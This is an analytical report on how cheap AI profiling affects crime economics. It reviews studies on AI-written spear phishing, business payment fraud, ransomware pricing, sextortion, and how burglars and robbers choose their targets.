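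*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested phishing emails on 112 people. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules got clicks from 69% to 79%. AI-written emails therefore caught up by 2024 partly because the click rate for human-written emails fell.

The participants' own answers also helped the AI system find the right person, and it produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of them. An offender who starts with only an email address would often find less. Czybik and colleagues searched for the addresses of 7,741 university employees and found public information linked to only 52% of them.

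### Reworking the profit table

Heiding and colleagues estimated the profit from each kind of email by multiplying the chance of a click, the chance that a click produces money, and the amount stolen, then subtracting the costs. They took the amount stolen, $136, from an industry estimate. For the chance that a click produces money, they used the share of visitors to legitimate websites who buy something, which had a median of 2.35% and ranged from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink.

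At the median rate, an automated email brings in $1.72 (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136). The researchers subtracted five cents for the AI model and the domain, and 58 cents for one minute of human work at US wages, which leaves about $1.09. The email loses 19 cents at the lowest rate and earns $5.16 at the highest.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so the researchers concede that their profit estimates are probably too high. The table shows how much of this time would reduce the profit to zero at the median rate. The researchers used the Russian wage for offenders abroad, but the published version of the study, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), uses a global average instead.

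| Hourly wage | Profit per automated email | Follow-up per click that removes the profit | Same time, per completed theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.55 (US) | $1.09 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| $5.47 (Russia) | $1.58 | 32 minutes | 23 hours |
| $2.25 (global average) | $1.63 | 81 minutes | 57 hours |

Three and a half minutes is very little time if somebody has to deal with every click. But a fake login page can collect passwords unsupervised, so the offender may work only on the one click in 43 that leads to a theft, and in that case the last column is the fairer test. An offender on Russian wages would have 23 hours to get into an account and move the money, which is probably enough. An offender on US wages would have two and a half hours to do the same, for $136.

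### Where "50 times" comes from

The 2024 paper's most repeated claim is that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The researchers did not show how they calculated this figure. The closest comparison in their results uses the Russian wage and the highest conversion rate, where an expert earns $6.10 an hour and an automated system earns $338.60, about 55 times as much.

Nearly all of the gap in hourly earnings between the expert and the AI comes from the time Heiding and colleagues assumed for each email, which was 30 minutes for the expert and one minute for the AI. But the expert wrote one email and sent it to 24 people. If the 30 minutes are divided among them, the expert earns about $273 an hour, and AI earns only 24% more. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that one email would not work on a large and varied audience. If so, AI's advantage is in reaching people who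 have too little in common to be sent the same message.

Even if the expert needs 30 minutes per recipient, the system raises the profit per recipient only from $3.07 to $5.64. To earn 55 times as much per hour, the offender also has to find 30 times as many suitable recipients per hour. An offender attacking a single company would soon run out of them. The system also took about 260 hours to build, which the researchers valued at $16,120. At the median conversion rate and the Russian wage, an offender would have to email about 10,200 people to recover that.

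The same comparison gives a 36-fold gain with the lower wage in the published version, but Heiding and colleagues kept the phrase "up to 50 times".

Others have repeated the number with fewer qualifications. In a summary for an online forum, study author Kao and his colleagues wrote that AI cut costs by up to 50 times, rather than raising profits by that much. In January 2025 the blog Frank on Fraud (2025) dropped "up to" and wrote that AI makes fraud "50 Times More Profitable".

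Microsoft then included the claim in its 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, with click rates of 54% for AI emails and 12% for standard ones. These match the results from the 101 university participants. But most of the report's data came from Microsoft's own systems, so a reader could easily mistake the click rates for measurements of real attacks. Microsoft describes the difference as a 4.5-fold increase in a summary, but on a web page it describes AI-driven phishing as three times more effective than traditional campaigns.

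In the experiment covered by PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, human experts did just as well as the AI. The 4.5-fold gap was between a tailored email and a generic one, but PC Gamer described it in the headline as a gap between AI and human attempts.

### Clicks among university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025 or earlier, as part of the regular phishing training at a German university. Small AI models running on the researchers' own computer searched the web for each employee's address, wrote a short profile and then wrote an email, for less than three cents each. For 100 other employees, a researcher did the same job by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

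Personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients when they were automated and from 24.2% when a person wrote them. Generic emails got about 4%, whether a person or a model had written them. The reported gain from automated personalisation was 2.74 times.

Comparing personalised emails with all the generic ones overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less often. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. About 6% of them clicked, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.7 times as high.

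Even this smaller gain justifies spending three cents an email. Personalising 100 emails costs $3 and brings about four more clicks, so it is profitable if the average click is worth more than about 72 cents. In Heiding's median case, a click is worth $3.20. Three cents is still far too much for ordinary spam, so automated personalisation most affects people whose accounts are worth more than a spam recipient's but too little to justify seven minutes of a person's time.

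Offenders still make more money by writing to their most valuable targets themselves. At US wages, a human-written email is more profitable per recipient than a model-written one once an average click is worth about $28. At the Russian wage, the threshold is a little over $4. Better models would raise both thresholds.

More information about a person did not produce more clicks. Employees with short or medium-length profiles clicked on about 12% of the personalised emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles, so fewer specific details reached the email. Employees with the longest profiles may also be better known and more careful with strangers' emails. They clicked on a smaller share of the generic emails too, though that difference could be chance. An offender who paid a dollar or more to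 link a target's accounts might gain nothing from it.

The 10% figure could be too low for other settings, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing and the researchers used small models. It could also be too high, since they let the emails past the spam filter. They regard the figure as a lower bound.

Not everyone who clicks on a phishing email loses money. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a field test at a large university in which 684 people received AI-written emails of the kind an attacker might send from a colleague's account. Of the 87 people who clicked (12.7%), 35 entered data (5.1% of all recipients, or two in five of those who clicked). If Heiding's median conversion rate is right, only about one in 17 of the people who enter their details would lose money. That is plausible, since thieves have long had more stolen passwords than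 they could use.

The subject of the email also mattered in this test. Forty of the 227 people sent a message about something topical clicked on it, compared with one of the 216 sent a typical phishing message. An offender might gain more from a good topic than from a good profile of the target.

### What people say they find convincing

Other researchers have asked people to judge phishing emails, which shows why personal details work but not how often they do. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 US workers supplied details about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote simulated phishing emails for each of them. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. More personal versions added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. The participants knew the emails were fake.

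Across 1,436 ratings, the most personal emails were rated 7.6 points out of 100 more convincing than the least personal ones. People said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses to the least personal emails and 43.0% of responses to the most personal. Both percentages are much higher than the click rates in the university experiments, so stated intentions are a poor guide to how many people would click. The comparison between levels is more useful, and suggests that much of an email's credibility comes from a plausible workplace message, before the writer adds anything personal.

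Wrong details could make recipients suspicious, as when an email mentioned lesson plans that one participant had never written. In about a third of the comments on personal details, participants gave those details as a reason for doubt. The participants had supplied the details themselves, so an offender relying on web searches would probably make more mistakes.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five AI models write nearly 18,000 phishing emails to the account owners, but did not send them. Seventy other people then rated a sample of either these emails or real phishing emails on a five-point scale of suspicion. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Participants found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails.

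The real phishing emails came from a collection of reported attacks, which probably contains many of the easier ones to spot. The raters also could not tell whether the personal details were true. The researchers found that a generated email typically contained only one or two facts about the recipient, and that the model had made up most of the other names and places, which the recipient might have noticed.

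None of these experiments measured money lost, and records of real campaigns do little to make up for this. Heiding and colleagues report that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before capable chatbots. Francia and colleagues concluded that industry reports measure phishing too differently from one another to show whether attacks are becoming more targeted.

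### Fraud on business payments

The largest rewards from a convincing email usually come from companies. In business payment fraud, often called business email compromise, the offender poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. The FBI received roughly 21,400 complaints about it in 2024, with losses of about $2.8 billion, an average of about $129,000 per complaint. Francia and colleagues note that its median loss is the highest in the FBI's data.

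The offender needs to know who can make payments and whose instructions that person follows. To imitate a supplier, the offender also has to know which suppliers the company uses, how much it owes them and when payment is due. Staff pages and professional networking sites list many names and job titles, which an AI system can collect for a few cents, but they rarely include details of unpaid invoices.

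Those details are in the company's email, so an offender who can read an employee's mailbox has a great advantage, and cheap personalised phishing helps offenders get in. If two in five of the 330 employees who clicked in Czybik's experiment had entered a password, an offender would have had about 130 accounts, although a second login check would have protected some of them. Only a few of the accounts would belong to people who deal with payments, and finding the useful messages by hand could take days. A model can read the mail much faster, which may help the offender more than its ability to write a good phishing email.

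A well-informed email can still fail when it asks for something. In Francia's experiment, about three-quarters of the comments on an email's request cited the request as a reason for suspicion. Of the 62 comments about whether email was the right channel, 58 were negative. Employees who would normally hear about a change by telephone or through an internal system may check before they pay.

When the sums are large, research is also a small part of the cost unless very few targets pay. If launderers take 15%, as they typically do in US scams, they receive about $19,400 from an average loss of $129,000. If one target in 100 pays, researching 100 targets by hand costs about $1,900, so automating the research cuts the combined cost of research and laundering by only 9%. If one in 1,000 pays, research costs as much as laundering, and automating it halves the combined cost.

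Cheap research matters more for small companies. An offender who expects to steal $10,000 from one in every 1,000 targets would lose money researching them by hand, because the work would cost about $19,400 per 1,000. At five cents a target, it would cost $50. Many small firms that were unprofitable to target may therefore become profitable.

The offender still needs an account to receive the money. Mules in Krebs's interviews typically handled slightly under $10,000 each, and at that rate an average business payment would need about 13 mules. A shell company's account can take much more, but it requires false documents and preparation.

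An ordinary mule's account can handle payments of a few thousand dollars, so cheaper research on targets should push offenders towards smaller companies as long as mules are easy to find. If mules are scarce, offenders will use them for the largest payments their accounts can handle, which will give small firms some protection.

The FBI recorded no surge by 2024. Complaints were almost unchanged from about 21,500 in 2023, and losses fell slightly from $2.9 billion. Much stronger models have appeared since then, and companies do not report every fraud. But language models could already write a fluent invoice email in 2023, so the difficulty of writing well was probably not what had been limiting this crime.

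## Ransomware and blackmail

Criminals who get into a company's computers can demand money from the company directly instead of tricking its staff into paying a false invoice. In a ransomware attack, they encrypt the company's files, steal copies of them, or both, and then demand payment to restore the files or keep them private. Unlike burglars, extortionists have to decide how much to demand as well as whom to target, and information about the victim can help with both.

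### How ransomware groups choose companies

Many ransomware groups attack whichever companies they can get into. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that 26% of ransomware attacks began with a malicious email, 24% with phishing, 23% with stolen passwords and 18% with a flaw in the victim's software. Some groups buy stolen passwords from access brokers, criminals who sell ways into other people's networks. These groups choose from a list of companies with a known way in, so they don't have to search for rich firms with weak security.

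Other groups choose a piece of software and attack everyone who uses it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the group Clop did this in 2021. Clop stole data from more than 100 organisations through a flaw in a file-transfer product. The flaw had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, it would have cost at most $3,000 per victim. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, estimates that nearly 25% of Clop's victims paid, which would have earned the group tens of millions of dollars.

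The drawback is that the attacker gets whatever data those customers happen to hold. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that Clop named about 71 victims in its latest campaign. The security company GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. Clop had taken mostly engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a company than customers' personal details do. ShinyHunters, which also steals data without encrypting anything, has received about $600,000 per victim in the payments GuidePoint could trace.

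The number of employees is a weak predictor of which organisations suffer extortion, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In that report, organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees made up about 76% of cases in the second quarter of 2026. Individual large companies still face a higher risk. Meurs et al. (2025) estimated that ransomware groups attacked 1.3% of large Dutch companies a year and 0.6% of medium-sized ones. Attackers may prefer larger firms, but the difference could also arise because larger firms have more employees to deceive and more computers to leave unprotected.

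Attacks on deliberately chosen victims seem to be more severe than opportunistic ones. *Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 50 organisations in Britain and North America that found this difference.

The most selective group with a public record is probably the Silent Ransom Group, which steals files from US law firms without encrypting them. Somebody leaked thousands of its messages in October 2026. According to Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, the group took $207 million from 27 firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, warns that the messages mix apparent records of real extortion with boasting and abandoned plans. Chainalysis linked some of the cryptocurrency addresses to known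 extortions by the group but could not verify the rest.

Luna Moth had little need for AI to find the large law firms it targeted, because such firms are well known and publish their lawyers' names and specialisms. It put its effort into staffing the attacks. Palmer (2026), in *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*, describes callers and technical attackers working together on a single target, and the group also sent recruits into victims' offices. Free research on targets would save such a group very little.

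### Who pays, and how much

The best evidence on payments comes from the Netherlands, where Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, combined police reports with the records of a company that helps victims recover. Of 430 organisations attacked between 2019 and 2022, 121 paid (28%). The average payment was €431,000 and the median only €35,000, so a few large payments supplied most of the money.

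| Victims | Share that paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | 44% | €708,000 |
| Not insured | 24% | €133,000 |
| Data stolen | 40% | €1,231,000 |
| No confirmed theft | 25% | €89,000 |
| Backups that worked fully | 11% | €1,513,000 |
| Backups that could not be restored | 58% | €361,000 |

These groups overlap, since large companies are more likely to have both insurance and valuable data. The researchers therefore ran a regression on 382 of the attacks to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Working backups greatly reduced the chance that a victim paid. Insurance, data theft and revenue had no detectable effect on that decision, but they did affect the amount. Among victims that paid, insured ones paid about 2.7 times as much as uninsured ones, and victims of data theft paid about 4.4 times as much as others, although the paper's abstract gives 2.8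 and 5.5. The paper's revenue figures also conflict. Depending on which is right, a company with ten times the revenue paid between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much.

Computer Weekly reported these results as showing that insured companies pay 2.7 times more often, which is a different and much stronger claim. It is less settled whether theft makes payment more likely, though the 2022 study, which used only police reports, found that it did.

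An outsider can look up a company's revenue but cannot easily see its backups or insurance policy. A group that researches companies before attacking can therefore roughly estimate how much one might pay, but learns little about whether it will pay. The group can find out much more once it is inside the company's network. Tom Meurs, who led the Dutch studies, told Computer Weekly that criminals often search a victim's network for insurance documents and adjust their demands to match.

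A smaller share of victims pay now than in the past. Veeam, which owns Coveware, reports in its *Cyber Extortion Review* that the average annual payment rate in Coveware's cases fell from 77% to 24% over seven years. In the third quarter of 2026, victims resolved nearly 80% of incidents without paying, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Just under 21% of GuidePoint's clients paid in the same quarter, though that was only about six of 29. Among Coveware clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted, a record low of 15% paid in the second quarter.

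One reason is that victims have learned how little they get for their money. When police took down the group LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete.

The median ransom payment in Coveware's cases was $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and the mean was just over $1 million. Coveware's clients are probably not typical victims, because they hired a negotiator. Chainalysis, which traces payments whether or not the victim sought help, found a median of nearly $60,000 for 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

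### Charging each victim a different price

Suppose a group has broken into ten companies. Six would pay nothing, because they have good backups or refuse on principle. Of the other four, one would pay up to $1 million, one up to $300,000, and two up to $100,000 each. If the group demands the same amount from every company, it makes the most by asking for $1 million, which one company would pay. Asking for $300,000 would bring in $600,000 from two companies, and asking for $100,000 would bring in $400,000 from four.

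A group that knew each company's limit could demand exactly that amount, which economists call price discrimination, and collect $1.5 million. In the example, the extra information is worth $500,000, or $50,000 for each company breached, and four companies pay instead of one.

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) argued, from a survey of what individuals would pay to recover their files, that criminals have a strong reason to tell victims apart if the most profitable single price is so high that most would refuse it. In the survey, easily observed facts were poor predictors of what a person would pay. Women would have paid £326 on average and men £233, and the correlation with age was only 0.07.

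Ransomware groups already charge different prices. In the 2022 Dutch study, the eCh0raix ransomware strain carried a fixed demand, which averaged €750 across its ten victims. The group Conti demanded an average of €6.6 million from 19 victims, whose median revenue was about €31 million. These averages are rough because more than half of all the police reports did not record the initial demand. The group Medusa published its demands in early 2025, and *STINER* (2026) found a median of $320,000 and a maximum of $4 million.

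A group can also haggle to find out the most a victim will pay. Dutch victims who negotiated spent an average of 111 hours doing so. Haggling takes the attackers' time as well, and a victim who pleads poverty may be telling the truth. The group could learn the victim's limit faster from bank statements and an insurance policy.

### An AI model that read the accounts

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. The model took part in nearly every stage, from finding weaknesses to writing the ransom notes. It also read the stolen financial records and worked out how much to demand. According to The Hacker News (2025), the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

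Anthropic could see what the criminal asked the model to do, so this is good evidence that somebody has used AI to set ransoms. It doesn't show that the ransoms were well chosen, because that would require knowing how many victims paid and how much a human extortionist would have got from them.

A model's mistakes would probably matter less in setting the demand than in choosing whom to attack, because an attacker who asks for too much can usually lower the demand. Asking for too little costs the attacker more, because the victim will not offer to pay more.

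Automation should change ransom demands most for small victims. Reading a company's accounts and contracts by hand might take several days, which is worthwhile if the ransom could reach $1 million but not if the limit is $20,000. Small firms have therefore been more likely to face a standard demand, which many could not afford or would not consider. If a model can read the same documents for a few dollars, small firms will receive demands close to the most they can pay.

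A law firm's archive can hold far more documents than a small group could read, so automated reading may also help attackers find the most damaging files. Meurs and his colleagues recorded larger payments after data theft, and GuidePoint's account of Clop suggests that the kind of data stolen matters a good deal to whether victims pay. Victims still have to believe that paying will keep the files secret, and the LockBit case gives them good reason to doubt it.

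### More attacks or better-chosen ones

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyber attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that criminals were combining cheap AI models with software built for testing companies' defences. The agency said these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. The tools exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

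The rise seems to have been recent. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Japan's figures rose even more sharply. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least a sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how the attackers chose their victims or how many demanded a ransom.

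One campaign shows that an attack may involve little target selection. Hinton reports that a single attacker used hundreds of AI agents against a common type of print-management server and broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, the first 11 of them in 26 seconds. The attacker chose organisations by the software they ran, as Clop had done, and could have sorted them by wealth only before the campaign or after breaking in.

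If better selection were driving the rise, victims should be richer or more willing to pay, whereas greater capacity should lead to more victims, with a smaller share of them paying. The evidence mostly fits greater capacity. GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on ransomware groups' websites in the third quarter of 2026, 75% more than a year earlier. Check Point, another security company, counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). However, companies with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19% of Coveware's cases in a single quarter, which is some evidence for better selection.

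The websites exaggerate the growth because groups often remove victims who pay. When fewer victims pay, the lists get longer even if the number of attacks stays the same. If payers never appeared on the lists, GuidePoint's fall in the payment rate from 50% to 21% would alone add 58% to the count, and real attacks would have grown by only about 11%. On the same assumption, Coveware's smaller fall, from an average of 24% in 2025 to about 20%, would imply growth of about 66%. Coveware's figure is probably the better guide, since GuidePoint's is based on so few cases, but neither company's clients are representative of all victims.

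GuidePoint concludes that insurers should stop assuming that the effort an attack takes limits how many companies are attacked. This seems right for small companies. Suppose one small firm in five would pay $10,000, so a break-in earns $2,000 on average. An attack that takes $5,000 of skilled labour loses money, but one that an AI agent carries out for $200 makes $1,800, even if the attacker knows nothing about the firm beforehand.

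Groups would then sort their victims later, after the break-in. A group with more break-ins than its negotiators can handle could have a model read the data stolen from each company and pass on the most promising cases. The main limits would become negotiators' time and victims' willingness to pay, followed by the cost of laundering large sums. Using models to read company data would therefore affect which thefts lead to ransom demands, and how large those demands are, more than it would affect whose files are stolen.

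### Blackmail over intimate images

Blackmailers who threaten to publish intimate images also sell a promise of silence that the victim cannot verify, but their victims are individuals, and many are children. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the FBI and US Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of minors blackmailed for money in this way, involving at least 12,600 victims, most of them boys. The FBI linked the crime to at least 20 suicides. Thorn, a child-protection charity, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects US reports of child exploitation, analysed such reports in *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024). About 90% of the victims they identified were boys aged 14 to 17.

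*Sextortion* (Henry and Umbach, 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which about one in seven said that someone had threatened to share intimate images of them. The most common offenders were current or former partners. They already know the victim and often want something other than money, so cheap data about strangers changes almost nothing for them.

Automated target selection also gives limited help to strangers who blackmail teenagers. Teenagers have little money, whatever their families earn, and fear and shame influence their decision to pay far more than wealth does. Financial records, which help a ransomware group set its price, are therefore almost useless to these blackmailers. The FBI has traced many of them to West Africa and Southeast Asia, where American police cannot easily arrest them, so the risk of punishment deters them less than it would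 in the United States.

AI lets blackmailers threaten people who have never shared an intimate image. The FBI warned in 2023 that some blackmailers were fabricating explicit images from ordinary photographs. This widens the group of possible victims but does not make offenders better at choosing among them.

Platforms and payment companies can close offenders' accounts, and victims can weaken the threat by telling somebody. Many are too ashamed to do so, which leaves parents and police unaware of the crime. The FBI warns that paying rarely ends the demands. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a free service, Take It Down, that helps people remove intimate images from participating platforms if the images were taken before they turned 18.

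## Burglary, robbery and stalking

Blackmailers and fraudsters can work from another continent, but burglars and street robbers have to go to their victims. Information about a million people is worth much less to an offender who can reach only a few thousand of them. Cheap profiling could still help burglars and robbers if they now spend much time or money looking for targets, but most have told researchers that they spend very little of either.

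### How burglars find a house

*Choosing the Target* (Wright and Decker, 1996) reports on interviews with 105 people who were committing burglaries in St. Louis between 1989 and 1992. The researchers took 70 of them back to the sites of recent burglaries and asked why they had chosen those buildings over similar ones nearby.

When these burglars needed money, even in a hurry, most already had a house in mind and knew something about its occupants' routine. They had usually noticed it while going about their day and casually watched it afterwards. Some knew the people who lived there or had a tip from somebody who did. Because they already knew of houses they had not yet burgled, finding a target was probably not what limited their burglaries.

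A larger survey also found that burglars did little research on their targets. Blevins, Kuhns and Lee (2012), in *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, collected questionnaires from 422 men and women in prison for burglary in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio. About 12% said they typically planned their burglaries, 41% usually acted on the spur of the moment, and 37% said it varied. When they did plan, nearly half carried out the burglary within a day. Just over a third gathered information about a target first. Nearly one in five had information from an insider, and about as many had it from a friend.

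Only 28% of the prisoners invited took part, and careful planners may be less likely to end up in prison. The alarm industry's research foundation paid for the survey, according to Westside Seattle's *For tips on preventing crime, just ask a burglar*. That is a reason to be wary of the finding that an alarm would send about 60% of burglars elsewhere, but the industry had no obvious stake in the finding about how long burglars spend planning.

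Burglars' motives help explain their haste. Of those who gave a main reason for burgling, 51% named drugs and 37% named money. Somebody who wants to buy heroin that evening will not spend a week comparing houses, even if software makes the comparison effortless.

Burglars care whether anybody is at home, and they judge it quickly. Kavanagh (2008), in *Modeling Burglars' Occupancy Decisions*, showed each of 40 convicted burglars in a Newfoundland prison photographs of 20 houses and asked whether anyone had been in at the time, which researchers had checked by knocking on the doors. The burglars did better than chance. A simple rule that used an average of 1.08 clues per decision predicted 80% of their answers, more than two models that used all 16 clues. The clue that most influenced the burglars was whether there was a vehicle outside, which was also the best guide to whether anyone was in.

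The burglars took an average of 25 minutes, or about 75 seconds per house, to look at every photograph twice, explain their answers and rate the 16 clues. They had nothing at stake and could not ring the doorbell, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long burglars hesitate in a real burglary. But its results are consistent with the other studies that *PAUSED for Thought* reviews, in which burglars used quick rules of thumb rather than weighing up each house at length.

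### Why burglars stay close to home

Burglars also choose among neighbourhoods, and profiling might be expected to lead them to richer ones. Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta (2005), in *How Do Residential Burglars Select Target Areas?*, analysed 548 burglaries by 290 people living in The Hague, a city with 89 residential neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood in their model has a score, V, which adds up its characteristics, each multiplied by a weight. The probability that a burglar chooses neighbourhood j is

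e^(V_j) / (sum of e^(V) over all 89 neighbourhoods)

The researchers then found the weights that best fitted the burglars' actual choices. Part of the score depends on where the burglar lives, so the same neighbourhood can be attractive to one burglar and not to another.

| Difference between two neighbourhoods | Odds that the burglar chooses it |
|---|---|
| 1 km closer to the burglar's home | 1.67 times as high |
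| 1,000 more homes | 1.35 times |
| 10 points more ethnically mixed, on a 100-point scale | 1.15 times |
| 10 percentage points more single-family houses | 1.13 times |
| Average home worth €100,000 more | 1.05 times (could be chance) |

Bernasco and Nieuwbeerta expected ethnic mixing to matter because neighbours who do not know one another are less likely to notice or challenge a stranger. Single-family houses have more doors and windows at ground level.

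Distance mattered far more than wealth. A neighbourhood 3 km further away had about a fifth of the odds of being chosen. If the property-value estimate is right, the average home would have to be worth about €1 million more to offset one extra kilometre, but neighbourhood averages in The Hague ranged from €45,000 to €375,000. Even at the top of the estimate's plausible range, the difference would have to be nearly €200,000.

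The Hague's police solved only 7% of residential burglaries, and they may find it easier to catch people who steal near home. The study also left out burglaries by groups and those outside the city. Some burglars do travel, since the American prisoners reported trips of up to 250 miles. But Richard Wright told a television station that most of the offenders he had interviewed in St. Louis stayed near home, according to his university (UMSL, 2011).

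Burglary is easier on familiar streets. The burglar knows the ways out, looks less like a stranger, and has often learned without trying when residents are home. A model using public data could supply some of this knowledge about a distant suburb, but the burglar would still have to drive there, pass unnoticed and get home with the goods.

Burglars also learn from their own crimes. A burgled house is at higher risk of being burgled again (repeat burglary), and for a time so are the houses around it (near-repeat burglary). Researchers who studied ten areas in five countries found a raised risk within 200 metres of a burgled home for at least two weeks. In Auckland and Wellington, 12% of burglaries took place within 200 metres and seven days of an earlier one, compared with 23% in Newcastle, England.

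Some of these pairs must be coincidences, since burglaries cluster in certain streets anyway. But burglars interviewed in other studies have admitted going back to the same house, and some like neighbouring houses because the layout is familiar. A burglar who was in the house next door last week has better information than a profile could provide, without paying for it.

### What free information would save

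The burglar in the first section's example spent two days on the search, which cost $300, and faced an expected punishment of $400. The interviews suggest that most burglars spend far less time searching. At the same daily earnings, an hour's search costs about $19, or 4.5% of the combined cost of search and punishment. If AI made the search free and burglaries rose in proportion to the fall in cost, there would be about 5% more of them. Including the costs of travel, breaking in and selling the goods would make the effect smaller still.

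Thieves often get a poor price for what they steal. About 65% of the American prisoners who stole goods tried to get rid of them immediately. The most common buyers were strangers, pawn shops and second-hand dealers, who have little reason to pay a hurried seller a good price.

Information could be worth more if it reduced the burglar's risk. If knowing a family was abroad halved his 2% chance of conviction, the expected punishment would fall by $200, more than ten times the value of the hour saved. Even then, he might not trust the information completely. Wright (2001), in *Searching a Dwelling*, found that most burglars' first concern once inside was to make sure nobody was at home.

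### Robbers look for cash

Street robbers need even less information about their victims. In 1994 and 1995 the same St. Louis researchers, Wright and Decker, interviewed 86 active robbers, whom they found through a former offender and an active armed robber. According to *Robbers on Robbery*, 85% of them typically robbed people in the street. They looked for one or two things, above all a good hiding place and a way to escape, and nearly ignored the rest of the scene. They wanted victims who were carrying plenty of cash.

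In *Armed Robbers in Action*, Wright and Decker (1997) report that 43 of the 73 street robbers usually robbed people who were themselves breaking the law, and that 35 of those 43 preferred drug dealers. Dealers carried cash and drugs, were unlikely to call the police, and were easy to find. One robber explained, "I don't really look for drug dealers, they're just there."

A ranking of targets by wealth would have misled some of the robbers who chose law-abiding victims. They avoided people who looked prosperous because they believed the well-off used cheques and credit cards and carried little cash. Others knew where the rich were but stayed away. One man called an exclusive shopping mall on the edge of the city his perfect place for a robbery. He had already committed one there but would not risk another, because the police could easily catch him on the drive home.

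These interviews come from one city in the mid-1990s, when people carried more cash, and a robber today may be more interested in a phone. But a robber still has to find somebody with something worth taking, at a particular moment, in a place that allows escape. He can learn this better by standing on the corner than by searching a database. The exception is a robber who wants something that a victim keeps at home or can transfer, and attacks on cryptocurrency holders are the main example.

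### A prediction from 2010

People have worried before that online information would help burglars. In February 2010 Dutch developers launched Please Rob Me, a website that collected public posts from users of Foursquare, a location-sharing app, and presented each post as news of an empty home. The developers wanted to warn people about what they were sharing. In 2011 Friedland, a British home-security company, publicised a survey of 50 former burglars, more than three-quarters of whom believed thieves were using social media to choose houses.

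Burglary kept falling despite the prediction. The FBI estimated about 2.2 million burglaries in the United States in 2010 and about 1.1 million in 2019, although far more people were posting holiday photographs by then. The prediction was still reasonable, because the posts were free and up to date, and they concerned occupancy, which burglars care about more than almost anything else.

The posts may still have helped some burglars. Burglary was already falling, and might have fallen faster without them. The former burglars surveyed gave their opinions about what other thieves did, and a company that sold doorbells and alarms paid for the survey. Still, if location posts had removed a serious obstacle for ordinary burglars, the halving of burglaries would be very hard to explain.

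The test is less conclusive for AI because in 2010 somebody had to match a post from an airport to a home address by hand, which was hardly worth doing for a house that might contain $1,000 worth of goods. AI can now do some of that work for a few dollars, including linking pseudonymous accounts to real names. But most of the burglars in these studies could already tell whether a house was empty by walking past it.

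### Athletes' homes and freight

Researching a target is most worthwhile for burglars when the house holds very valuable goods and the owner's absences are public. In December 2024 burglars took jewellery, watches and other luxury goods worth about $1 million from the basketball player Ja Morant's home while he was playing in a game. Investigators believe the group followed game schedules and public events to find out when athletes would be away, according to *Hispano recibe dos años de prisión por su participación en robos* (Miguel, 2026). One member, Ariel Viera, received a two-year sentence for conspiring to move stolen goods across state lines.

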